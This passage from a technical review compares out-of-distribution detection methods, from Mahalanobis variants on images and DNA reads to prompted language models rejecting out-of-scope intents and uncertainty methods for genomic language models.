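Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add a second term. They noticed that a familiar image usually lies close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, while for an unfamiliar image the nearest class stands out less. Their score therefore also rewards a large variance among the distances $d_c$ to the different classes:

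$$s_{\text{MahaVar}}(x) = -\min_{c}\, d_c(x) + \alpha \cdot \text{Var}_c\bigl[d_c(x)\bigr]$$

Suppose one input has distances of 4, 12, 12 and 12 to four classes, and another has 4, 6, 6 and 6. The Mahalanobis score is −4 for both. The variances are 12 and 0.75, so MahaVar ranks the first input as more familiar.

Kim and Yoon explain the pattern by neural collapse. In classifiers trained for a long time, each class tends to shrink towards its mean while the means spread out until they are equally far apart. Kim and Yoon prove that, under simplified versions of these conditions, familiar inputs have a higher variance than unfamiliar inputs that are not closely aligned with any class mean.

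The detectors were compared on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the results were averaged over three networks. SSB-Hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets. The classes in SSB-Hard were chosen for their similarity to those in ImageNet.

| AUROC | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 70.8% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| NINCO (near) | 78.8% | 78.0% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
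| iNaturalist (far) | 87.7% | 84.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Textures (far) | 82.6% | 89.1% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 83.9% | 84.7% | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| Average | 80.8% | 80.2% | 87.8% | 88.6% |

Scaling the embeddings improved detection far more than the variance term did. MahaVar had the best average of the 17 detectors compared, but with a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, it also accepted 76% of SSB-Hard images. Choosing its weight $\alpha$ requires validation images from unfamiliar classes. Without them, a developer could set $\alpha$ too high. With one network, raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the AUROC on validation images from 92.8% to 89.3%.

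A detection method can also fail when developers change the network, even if the images stay the same. SCALE and ASH-S, which adjust a network's internal activations, were the best methods on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but their average AUROCs on Swin-B, a transformer, were 63.6% and 23.2%.

Newer scores have not made pre-training less important. Kim and Yoon tested MahaVar on CIFAR-100 with a small network, ResNet-18, and it averaged 83.8% over six OOD sets. In 2021, Fort and colleagues had already reached 96% with the ordinary Mahalanobis score and a large pre-trained network, though that figure is for CIFAR-10 as the only OOD set. Kim and Yoon's main comparison leaves out the relative Mahalanobis score, so it does not show whether scaling the embeddings makes the subtraction unnecessary.

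In *probly*, a software library and benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of measuring uncertainty with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Deep ensembles still clearly beat a single network at detecting far-OOD images. Evidential models, which are designed to estimate their own uncertainty in one run, were among the worst at this. The single network was highly competitive when the task was to withhold answers likely to be wrong, so ensembles are easier to justify for detecting unfamiliar images than for catching ordinary mistakes.

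The comparisons described here don't include results for Mahalanobis++ or MahaVar on the DNA benchmark or CLINC150. Scaling embeddings to length 1 would be easy to try on both datasets. The variance term may add little for ten bacterial genera, because it raised average AUROC by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, compared with 1.1 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100.

### Why detection is harder on DNA

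After pre-training and fine-tuning, the relative Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 97.6% on queries, 93.1% on images and 72.0% on DNA. The tests differ in too many ways for any single experiment to explain the gap, but some comparisons rule out simple explanations, starting with those that involve no pre-training. In the table, the accuracy and MSP figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the relative score figures come from Ren, Fort and colleagues.

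| Test | Known classes | Accuracy on known classes | MSP: AUROC | Relative Mahalanobis: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 10 | 95.8% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 100 | 80.4% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| DNA | 10 | 84.4% | 64.0% | 69.0% |

The number of classes may influence which features a network learns, but it cannot explain why detection is harder on DNA. CIFAR-10 and the DNA benchmark both have ten known classes, yet their AUROCs differ by more than 20 points with either score. CLINC150 has the most classes and the highest AUROC.

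The DNA network labels its known classes more accurately than the CIFAR-100 network does, but is much worse at detecting new ones. Difficulty in classifying the known inputs therefore doesn't fully explain poor detection either.

Pre-training widened the gap but did not create it. Relative scores on CIFAR-100 and DNA differed by 12 points for networks trained from scratch and by 21 points for fine-tuned transformers.

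Masked language modelling is unlikely to be the obstacle in itself, because BERT learned in the same way. Without fine-tuning, the relative score reached 92.0% with BERT on CLINC150 and 60.4% with the DNA transformer. But in pre-training, BERT learned from about 3 billion words on many subjects, including most that users ask about. The DNA transformer learned from roughly 275 to 425 million letters, depending on which validation reads the team included, and most of these letters came from the ten known genera. These experiments cannot separate the effects of the amount of data, its variety and the nature of DNA.

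The networks also differed. Of those not pre-trained, the DNA network had one convolutional layer and the image network had 28 layers. Two fine-tuned image networks differed by 8.5 points in the relative score on the same test, so a better network might narrow the gap on DNA but probably not close it.

A 250-letter DNA read may contain no sign of the genus it came from, whereas a photograph usually shows the whole object. None of these experiments varied read length, but the outlier-exposure test gives a lower limit on how much information the reads contain. With 100 example reads from each new genus, the AUROC was 88%, so reads of this length contain enough information for at least that score. The gap between this and the 72% reached without such examples must come from the detectors' lack of data on the new genera, and only the remaining 12 points could reflect a limit of short reads.

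**Closeness of the classes and choice of OOD examples.** These two explanations are hard to separate, because the choice of OOD examples also determines how close they are. Their combined effect can be as large as the whole gap. In Kim and Yoon's test, the same networks and score gave 96.8% on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants, and 73.0% on SSB-Hard. Changing only the OOD images made a difference of about 24 points, and the lower figure is close to the best results on DNA.

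Queries show a similar effect. Recall fell by almost 19 points when Zhang and colleagues replaced CLINC150's out-of-scope queries with unsupported banking requests. The high AUROC on CLINC150 is therefore partly due to which out-of-scope queries the workers wrote. Because the DNA benchmark was split by date, its new genera include several close relatives of the known ones.

DNA may therefore be no harder than photographs when the out-of-distribution inputs are equally close to the training data. Nobody can check this directly, because genetic distance between bacteria and resemblance between photographs have no common scale. Within the DNA benchmark, genetic distance explained at most about a third of the variation in difficulty between genera.

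Image researchers know many ways to alter a picture without changing its class, such as flipping it or shifting its colours. Training on altered copies teaches a network to ignore such differences. Liu and colleagues used one such method, AugMix, to raise the AUROC of an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 89.3% to 92.3%, although the gain was only 0.3 points when the two datasets swapped roles. They say that good alterations are hard to find for DNA. Changing one letter may have no effect or may disable a gene, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the sequence alone.

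Read length would be the easiest factor to test. The benchmark's reads come from much longer genomes, so researchers could cut new reads of 500 or 1,000 letters from the same bacteria and train the same networks on them. If the AUROC rose sharply, short reads would be a large part of the problem. If it barely changed, the closeness of the genera or the narrow pre-training data would be more likely causes.

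## Large language models as intent classifiers

A large language model can classify requests without training on the supported intents if its prompt lists them. On CLINC150, prompted models catch roughly as many out-of-scope queries as a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a well-chosen threshold. Results elsewhere vary far more. When a contact-centre software company tested 22 models in November 2026, individual models recognised from 1% to 87% of unsupported requests.

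### A choice instead of a score

The prompt contains the list of intents, sometimes a few example queries for each, and an instruction to answer "none" when nothing fits. *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) presented each intent to GPT-4o as a tool, a named function the model can call, and added a tool called "fallback". GPT-4o had to call a tool and could not reply in free text. It received only the names of the intents in the zero-shot version, and also 10 or 45 example queries per intent in the few-shot versions.

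The few-shot prompt also shows how narrowly to interpret an intent. In one of its examples, the list of intents includes cancelling a credit card, but the correct response to "I want to cancel my account" is "fallback".

An embedding detector gives every query a score, so a developer can trace the whole ROC curve by moving the threshold. A prompted language model returns only the name of an intent, which gives a single point on that curve. If the model rejects 86% of out-of-scope queries and 4% of in-scope ones, for example, curves through that point can have an AUROC anywhere from about 83% to 99%. Studies of prompted models therefore usually report recall, precision or F1 instead. To trade one kind of error for the other, the developer has to reword the prompt and measure again.

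A score is available if the developer can read the model's internal probabilities. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, gave each option a short code, such as A or B, and computed the probability $q(c \mid x)$ that the model's next symbol would be each code $c$. They then rescaled these so that the listed options add up to one:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{q(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} q(c' \mid x)}$$

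The probability of "none" can then serve as an OOD score. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option and generates no text, on encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. When the correct category was missing from the list, Jev chose "none" 82.4% of the time. A threshold on the probability of "none", tuned on labelled entries, raised this to 98.8% and wrongly rejected 3.6% of entries whose category was listed.

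Such thresholds may not work on a task other than the one they were tuned on. For example, a threshold tuned on encyclopedia entries with two listed categories rejected 69.3% of short texts about emotions, although the right emotion was on the list.

### GPT-4o on unsupported requests from supported domains

Sali and Toraman withheld half the intents in each of six datasets and used the queries for those intents as the OOD inputs. Three datasets were public: CLINC150, BANKING77 and a finance dataset with 38 intents. The other three came from real banking, insurance and telecommunications applications and had only about 5 to 10 training queries per intent.

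Their baseline was a small sentence encoder with frozen weights and a trained classification head, which rejected queries when its confidence was below 0.9. They also built a hybrid, in which this classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o outputs yes or no for whether the query belongs to it. In the "contrastive" version below, GPT-4o also receives examples of the classifier's second and third choices.

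| F1 | CLINC150: known | CLINC150: unknown | BANKING77: known | BANKING77: unknown | Insurance: known | Insurance: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained baseline | 95.9% | 70.4% | 92.7% | 61.1% | 72.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o, names only | 88.5% | 84.5% | 77.2% | 71.6% | 77.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples per intent | 94.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 68.9% | 91.1% | 80.3% |
| Hybrid, contrastive | 95.5% | 95.7% | 93.3% | 80.2% | 85.7% | 88.5% |

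With about half the queries unknown, labelling every query unknown would give an F1 of about 67% on unknown queries. GPT-4o with examples barely exceeded that on BANKING77. The examples made it better at recognising known banking intents but lowered its recall on unknown ones from 66.0% to 54.9%. Sali and Toraman suspect that misleading intent names and overlapping examples make this dataset harder.

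The baseline is a weak example of a trained encoder, partly because its threshold was fixed in advance. In Zawbaa and colleagues' comparison with half of CLINC150's intents known, DA-ADB scored about as well on unknown queries as GPT-4o with examples, and DETER about as well as the hybrid, though the test set was somewhat different. GPT-4o's main advantage here is that it needed no training, not that it detected more unknown queries.

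Rewording the hybrid's prompt, much like moving a threshold, can improve detection of unknown queries while worsening classification of known intents. A sceptical prompt that told GPT-4o to look for subtle differences raised recall on BANKING77's unknown queries from 62.7% to 84.0% but lowered F1 on known intents from 93.0% to 89.7%.

Detection got worse as the list of intents grew. Sali and Toraman withheld 38 CLINC150 intents and gave GPT-4o 37, 74 or 112 of the others, with ten examples each. Recall on the withheld intents fell from 91.0% to 86.8% and then 78.1%. On the insurance data, it fell from 87.9% with 17 intents to 63.7% with 51. A longer list is more likely to include an intent that resembles the unsupported request, which would affect any classifier. The hybrid checks only one intent at a time, and its recall on CLINC150 fell by only three points with both prompts tested.

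The hybrid also reduced the differences between language models. With names only, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B caught about 55% of the unknown CLINC150 queries, compared with 81% for GPT-4o. In the hybrid, all three caught between 95% and 97%. However, the hybrid calls the language model for every query, even when the classifier's confidence is very high.

These models date from 2024. An earlier study, *Beyond the Known* (2024), tested ChatGPT on CLINC150 and BANKING77. Sali and Toraman cite its F1 of 33.8% for GPT-3.5 on BANKING77's unknown queries, compared with 71.6% for GPT-4o. The prompts and withheld intents differed, but the gap is probably too large for those differences to explain all of it.

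### Changing the share of unknown intents

In *Prompting for the Unknown*, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) varied the share of unknown intents from 0% to 60% on the CLINC150, BANKING77 and HWU64 datasets. They compared four language models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B) with three classifiers designed to learn from few examples. Each system had five labelled queries per known intent, but the language models received only the five examples most similar to the query being classified.

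The language models' F1 scores followed similar trends to the trained classifiers' as the share of unknown intents changed. The best language models often matched or outperformed the trained classifiers. Llama 3.1 8B was the weakest of the four language models. The ranking of the trained classifiers changed with the dataset and the share of unknown intents.

F1 on unknown queries also depends on the test mixture, as in the earlier tests with withheld intents. Here the mixture contained all the queries from unknown intents but only 40% of those from known ones. On CLINC150, a system that rejected every query would therefore have an F1 of 56% with a fifth of the intents unknown and 88% with three-fifths unknown.

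Grote and colleagues also compared two kinds of prompt. With an implicit prompt, the model chooses the query's class or answers "unknown". With an explicit prompt, the model decides only whether the query is an outlier, and a second prompt is used to assign the intent. With 20% of intents unknown, the implicit prompts had higher precision, while the explicit prompt without examples of unknown queries had the highest recall. Prompting directly about outliers seems to make the model more likely to label queries as outliers.

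The language models and the trained classifiers often missed different queries. Grote and colleagues took a majority vote within each group, using an implicit prompt for the language models.

| Share of unknown queries | Language models caught it | Language models missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifiers caught it | 19.4% | 18.6% |
| Trained classifiers missed it | 22.6% | 39.4% |

Each group caught at most 42% of the unknown queries, but together they caught 60.6%. Grote and colleagues did not build a system that rejects a query whenever either group does. Such a system would reach the higher recall and would also reject up to 15.4% of known queries, the share on which at least one group was wrong.

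### Sending only the uncertain queries to a language model

Zaera, Popa and colleagues combined a small classifier with a large language model in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. DistilBERT classifies requests when its uncertainty is low, and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classifies the rest.

The uncertainty estimate comes from DistilBERT's embeddings. A method called NNK-Means learns a set of typical vectors $d_i$ from the training queries and tries to rebuild each new embedding $z$ by adding up nearby ones with non-negative weights. The uncertainty is the part it cannot rebuild. In simplified form,

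$$s(z) = \min_{w_i \ge 0} \Bigl\lVert z - \sum_i w_i d_i \Bigr\rVert^2$$

Suppose the typical vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A query at (0.9, 0.3) is their midpoint, so its error is zero. For a query at (0, −1), the closest non-negative combination is the zero vector, so the error is 1.

If the error exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system sends the query to Llama with descriptions of DistilBERT's three most likely intents. Llama picks one of these intents or answers "out of scope". Otherwise, the system keeps DistilBERT's answer. The researchers tried thresholds of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Lower thresholds send more queries to Llama.

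Fine-tuning Llama required no out-of-scope queries. The researchers took five training queries per intent and used each one twice. In one copy, the three options came from DistilBERT's top predictions, and the right answer was the query's true intent. In the other, the options were three random wrong intents, and the right answer was "out of scope". These random options are probably easier to reject than the ones Llama is given in use, which resemble the query because they are DistilBERT's top predictions.

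The researchers used real messages from the three HINT3 chatbots and from their own company's system. The table shows overall F1.

| Queries sent to Llama | HINT3 average: no fine-tuning | HINT3 average: fine-tuned | Company data: no fine-tuning | Company data: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few (τ = 0.15) | 60.7% | 72.2% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| More (τ = 0.10) | 62.4% | 75.2% | 82.6% | 85.7% |
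| Most (τ = 0.05) | 62.8% | 76.1% | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| All | 62.3% | 75.7% | 74.8% | 85.0% |

On the company's data, results got worse as the untuned Llama handled more queries. After fine-tuning, the number of queries it handled made almost no difference, so sending it the fewest worked nearly as well as any other setting.

Out-of-scope detection was weaker than the overall F1 suggests. When the fine-tuned Llama handled all the company's messages, it caught 69.8% of the out-of-scope ones, up from 40.3% without fine-tuning, but only 50.8% of the messages it rejected were actually out of scope.

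Routing also limits recall, because DistilBERT can't label a query out of scope and the system accepts every query it doesn't send to Llama. For the fitness supplement chatbot, between 70% and 96% of out-of-scope messages reached Llama, depending on the threshold. At 70%, the system would have missed the other 30% even if Llama had made no errors.

Zaera and colleagues did not report latency or cost, but *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) gives figures that can be used to estimate what routing could save. A local RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds per query. Claude Haiku 4.5, called over the internet, took a median of 981 milliseconds and cost 25 cents per thousand queries. Sending only a fifth of queries to such a model would reduce the cost to 5 cents per thousand queries overall, and most users would notice no delay.

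The DistilBERT classifier was already handling tens of thousands of interactions a day, but Zaera and colleagues tested the complete routing system only on stored messages. Those messages reflect how real users write, but testing on them doesn't measure how well the system performs in live use, where requests change over time and a false rejection may make a user give up. Sali and Toraman likewise warn that results on their in-house data may differ from performance in production. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, also report a gain from passing BERT's outputs to a language model, but this result too comes from a fixed collection of conversations.

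### Newer models in 2026

Rodrigues and Vas compared Claude Haiku 4.5, given no examples, with a RoBERTa model they had trained on CLINC150 with "out of scope" as an extra class. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev 1.13 the 150 intents and an out-of-scope option. The last column is calculated from the recall and the precision or F1 that each paper reports.

| CLINC150, full test set | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | In-scope queries rejected |
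|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, extra class | 96.0% | 58.1% | about 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (August 2026) | 89.2% | 85.6% | about 3.5% |
| Jev 1.13 (September 2026) | 92.1% | 77.6% | about 1.1% |

Rodrigues and Vas conclude that the language model is much better at detecting out-of-scope queries, but their RoBERTa almost never rejected a query. Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa, which used an MSP threshold, came close to Claude on both recall and false rejections. Much of the 27-point gap in recall may therefore come from how readily each system rejects queries.

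Claude has a clearer advantage when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas divided CLINC150's intents between two imaginary applications, 75 each. A RoBERTa model trained on the first application scored 96.8% on it and 0% on the second, because the model had no outputs for the new intents. Claude received the relevant list each time and scored about 94% on both.

Developers can shorten a long list of intents by keeping only those whose example queries share the most words with the request. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* tested this on CLINC150. As the shortlist grew from two intents to ten, out-of-scope recall fell from 84% to 75% for Jev and from 85% to 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Laya, another model that chooses among listed options, recall rose from 83% to 99%, but only because it became much more likely to reject any query.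 With ten intents, it rejected almost half of the supported requests whose intent was on the list.

In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested newer models for the software company Dialpad. Each request came with 4 to 21 options, and 144 of the 762 requests matched no configured intent. Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev are "decision models", which return a probability for each option. The others are ordinary language models.

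| Model (November 2026) | Accuracy on supported requests | Recall on unsupported requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Decision-1 | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.5% | 29.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 92.1% | 21.5% |

The models that rarely rejected requests were more accurate on supported ones. If all errors are equally harmful, Jev is better than Gemini 3.8 Flash when fewer than about 8% of requests are unsupported, and Gemini is better above that, as in this test, where 19% were unsupported.

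Jev's confidence would be only partly useful for deciding which requests to send to a stronger model. On this task, Jev was right 97.1% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of at least 90%. But in 12 of its 14 confident errors, it assigned an intent to an unsupported request, and a system that sent on only uncertain cases would miss those requests.

The requests in this test were synthetic, and Laskar and colleagues did not measure live customer outcomes, so the test is another benchmark, though a private one.

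### Whether the models had seen the benchmarks

CLINC150 and its labels have been public since 2019, so later language models may have trained on them. BERT is older than the dataset, so it cannot have trained on it. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) write in *TypedBench* that CLINC150 and BANKING77 are widely represented in pre-training data, but the only sources they cite for this are the papers that introduced the datasets. Deußer and colleagues could not rule out such training for Jev, whose training data are secret, and Grote and colleagues raise the same doubt about the models they tested.

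Such leaks have happened with other benchmarks. According to *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023), a large collection of web text used to train several language models contained test sets copied from GitHub. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes test inputs that appear alone from those that appear with their labels. Leaked labels are worse because a model could memorise the answers, but leaked inputs alone can also make a zero-shot test misleading.

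Withholding intents does not prevent this, because a model that had memorized a query's original label, such as "bill due", could answer "fallback" when that label was missing from its list.

CLINC150's labelling errors offer a rough check for memorisation, since a model that had memorised the labels would tend to repeat the errors. The prompted model in Löwe and Silcock's study did not repeat the mislabelling of the lost report cards. The evidence this gives against memorisation is weak, because it comes from one model and a handful of queries.

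Jev detected 77.6% of out-of-scope queries on CLINC150 but only 21.5% on Dialpad's private data. The length of the intent list does not explain the gap, because Jev still detected 75% on CLINC150 with a shortlist of ten. Contamination could explain some of it, but so could unsupported requests in Dialpad's data that were closer to the supported ones, or a different description of the "none" option. Researchers could test for contamination by writing new out-of-scope queries in the style of the old ones and comparing recall on the two sets. Sharma and colleagues avoid contamination in their benchmark by generating new test items from explicit rules.

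### Requests the model could answer anyway

A general language model might answer a bank customer's question about last night's match, but the question is still out of scope for the bank's assistant because the bank decides which requests the assistant handles. The same question would be in scope for a sports service using the same model.

Recall on CLINC150 counts every missed out-of-scope query equally, but the harm from a miss depends on how the system responds. If the system uses the intent to trigger an action, it may make the wrong transfer or cancel the user's card. If the model replies in its own words, answering a sports question may do little harm, while a fluent answer about a mortgage service that the bank does not offer could mislead a customer.

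In *SCOPE* (2026), the system should decide whether to reject a request as outside the service's boundary before the model writes a full answer. The method scores the request using the model's internal representations of it, so a developer can again set a threshold. It also distinguishes changes in what the user wants from changes in how they phrase it.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also uses a language model's internal activity to keep the model within a chosen domain, and reports AUROC and FPR95. Detection was much harder when the unsupported requests came from the same dataset as the supported ones. On CLINC150, performance fell sharply for a 2-billion-parameter model because different intents shared much of their internal activity. A small language model may therefore be able to answer both supported and unsupported requests but represent them too similarly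 for a detector to separate them.

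## Newer genomic language models and unknown organisms

The 2021 DNA transformer learned mostly from ten bacterial genera. Researchers have since pre-trained much larger models, called genomic language models, on genomes from across the tree of life. Such a model may have learned from the DNA of an organism that the classifier built on it has no label for. There is little evidence so far that this makes unknown bacteria easy to detect. In a 2025 test with one of these models, the better of two methods detected withheld bacteria with an AUROC of only 64%.

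### Missing from the labels or from the pre-training

Genomic language models learn in one of two main ways. Some predict hidden letters from the letters on both sides, as the 2021 transformer did, and others predict each letter from the ones before it, as the 2019 LSTM did. Several work with short groups of letters instead of single ones. The table draws on *The DNA dialect*, a review by Veiner and Supek (2026).

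| Model | Pre-training data | What it predicts | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caduceus | Human genome | Hidden letters | up to 8 million |
| Nucleotide Transformer | Human and many other genomes | Hidden six-letter groups | 50 million to 2.5 billion |
| GENERanno | Bacteria and archaea | Hidden letters | 500 million |
| megaDNA | Viruses that infect bacteria | Next letter | up to 277 million |
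| METAGENE-1 | DNA from wastewater | Next group of letters | 7 billion |
| Evo 2 | All domains of life | Next letter | up to 40 billion |

Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, according to *Seven points on the current state of AI in genomics* (Blekhman, 2026). That is more than 20,000 times as many as the 2021 transformer had. Blekhman adds that the increase in scale has not brought the insight one might expect. Veiner and Supek likewise conclude that the choice of pre-training data and a design suited to the task often matter more than size.

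Under the class-based definition, a read from Dietzia is OOD for a classifier of ten other genera even if the encoder was pre-trained on Dietzia genomes. A bacterium that nobody has sequenced is missing from both the labels and the pre-training data, so a test that only withholds labels may be easier than detecting such a bacterium in a laboratory. CIFAR-10 was similarly an easier test for image networks that had already been trained on images of cats and trucks.

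The pre-training data can also include organisms that have no name. *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) describes GenomeOcean, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 219 terabytes of DNA data from environmental samples. Such samples contain many organisms that no reference collection includes.

*METAGENE-1* (2025) uses a language model's loss on a sequence, the negative log-likelihood per symbol, to detect unusual DNA in wastewater. A sequence counts as an anomaly if its loss exceeds a threshold. The paper compares 5,000 wastewater sequences with 5,000 each from humans, mice and a random generator, all at most 100 letters long. The loss clearly separated wastewater from the rest, and the human and mouse losses were closer to those of random sequences than to those of wastewater.

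Plain likelihood had worked poorly on the 2019 bacterial benchmark, but the wastewater test was easier in two ways. Mammals are only distantly related to most organisms in sewage, and the familiar sequences came from the model's own pre-training data, so the model may have been trained on them. The score also measures whether DNA resembles wastewater DNA in general, so an unnamed bacterium that is common in sewage should get a low loss, even though a classifier of known species would have no label for it.

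The 2019 benchmark would have a similar problem if researchers used it to test these models. Its 130 genera come from a public archive, so a model trained on public bacterial genomes has probably seen most of the sixty "new" ones. No such model appears to have a published result on the benchmark. The latest scores seem to be from 2022, when *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* used a small convolutional network without pre-training. The highest, 68.7% for an ensemble of SNGPs, is below the 75.5% that the likelihood ratio reached in 2019.

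The 2022 comparison also included Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that takes less computation. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training, runs each input several times and averages the predictions. On CLINC150 it raised the AUROC from 89.7% to 93.8%, but on DNA only from 64.0% to 64.1%.

### Temperature scaling

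Hearne and colleagues compared several ways to reduce overconfidence in genomic language models on familiar and unfamiliar data. They found that two very different methods, temperature scaling and epistemic neural networks, can make classification more reliable across several model designs and tasks.

Temperature scaling starts from a finished classifier and divides all its logits by one number, $T$, before the softmax:

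$$p_T(y=c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The developer leaves the network's weights alone and chooses the $T$ that gives the correct labels of some held-out examples the highest probability, which means minimising

$$-\sum_i \log p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If the classifier is overconfident on these examples, the best $T$ is above 1, which makes the classifier's probabilities more even. The top class never changes, so accuracy stays the same, as *Seasonal Arctic sea ice forecasting with probabilistic deep learning* notes of its own use of the method.

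Temperature scaling can improve a classifier's confidence estimates without improving its detection of out-of-distribution inputs. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, a 2026 comparison of models for grading eye disease, states that temperature scaling preserves the rank order of predictions and therefore the area under the ROC curve. This is true of maximum softmax probability (MSP) when there are two classes, but with three or more, the order of two inputs can change, as in this invented example.

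| | Logits for three genera | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read A | 10, 9, 0 | 73% | 62% |
| Read B | 2, 0, 0 | 79% | 58% |

Read A has one strong alternative to its top genus, and read B has two weaker ones. A higher temperature strengthens the weaker alternatives more, which helps detection only if read A is the familiar one. Since the developer fits $T$ to reads from known genera, the procedure does not favour changes that rank familiar reads above unfamiliar ones.

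A temperature fitted to familiar data may not even correct confidence on other data. *Reconstruction Fidelity and Confidence Reliability in Overlapped Radiation-Detector Pulse Analysis* (2026) tested this on signals distorted in five ways. Scaling with a temperature fitted to normal signals left the expected calibration error at 0.370, while a temperature fitted to distorted signals reduced it to 0.114. The distorted signals still belonged to known classes, whereas every prediction for a read from an unknown genus is wrong. Any confidence in such a prediction is too high, but a classifier with ten labels must give its top label at least 10% at any temperature.

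In a sample where 70% of the reads are unknown, a classifier that is 90% accurate on known genera classifies about 27% of all reads correctly. A temperature that brought its average confidence down to 27% would make its confidence on the known reads far too low. On the 2019 benchmark's mixture of known and unknown reads, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* found that temperature scaling improved on the unmodified classifier, but dropout did better.

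### Epistemic neural networks

A classifier can be uncertain about a read because the read is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) gives a single score for both kinds of uncertainty, while *microclass*, a software package for identifying bacteria from a marker gene, treats them separately. A sequence close to the boundary between two groups almost certainly belongs to one of them. A completely new sequence should be flagged separately because it may come from a sequencing error, two molecules joined by accident or a novel organism.

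Epistemic neural networks are meant to isolate the uncertainty that more training data could remove. The usual version adds a small network, called an epinet, to a large base network. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) describes earlier results in which this combination outperformed very large ensembles with a tiny fraction of the computation.

1. The base network computes the read's embedding $h(x)$ and its ordinary logits $\mu(x)$.
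2. The system draws a vector $z$ of random numbers.
3. The epinet takes the embedding and $z$ and adds two corrections to the logits, one that it has learned and one from a network with random weights that never change:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma_{\text{learned}}(h(x),z) + \sigma_{\text{fixed}}(h(x),z)$$

4. The system repeats this with other values of $z$, turns each set of logits into probabilities and averages them. The large network has to run only once.

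Each training step also uses random values of $z$, and the system is trained to predict the right label regardless of those values. The learned correction therefore comes to cancel the fixed one on reads like those in the training data. On other reads the two need not cancel, so predictions should vary with $z$.

Mutual information measures this variation. If $p_1, \dots, p_M$ are the predictions for $M$ values of $z$, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

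$$I(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Suppose one read gets 50% for Escherichia and 50% for Salmonella whatever the value of $z$. Another gets 90% and 10% for half of the values, and 10% and 90% for the rest. Both reads average 50% for each genus, so MSP is the same for both. The mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first read and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the second, so only the second looks unfamiliar by this measure.

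This separation can also make the detector miss a new genus. Lelliottia, from the 2019 test, resembles both Escherichia and Salmonella. If an epinet split its prediction for a Lelliottia read between those two genera the same way for every $z$, the mutual information would be zero and the detector would accept the read. The method also depends on how strongly the fixed correction changes predictions for unfamiliar inputs. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* suggests that the system needs a stronger prior, meaning a stronger fixed correction, to account for OOD inputs.

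### Withheld bacteria, archaea and viruses

*Uncertainty-Aware Fine-Tuning in Genomic Language Models* (Hearne and Rosen, 2025) compares an epinet with Monte Carlo dropout on a 100-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer. Hearne and Rosen froze the transformer's weights and trained only the added layers. In the main test, the classifier learned to identify bacteria, and the OOD reads came from withheld bacterial genomes and from other kinds of organism. Both methods used mutual information as the OOD score.

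| OOD reads | Monte Carlo dropout: AUROC | Epinet: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld bacteria | 52.7% | 64.3% |
| Archaea | 43.6% | 74.4% |
| Viruses | 44.7% | 77.5% |

The epinet was better in every row, by 12 to 33 points. Part of its lead comes from dropout's poor results on archaea and viruses, where dropout was usually more certain about the unfamiliar reads than the familiar ones. Archaea are single-celled organisms as distinct from bacteria as animals are, yet the epinet still put about a quarter of the archaea pairs in the wrong order.

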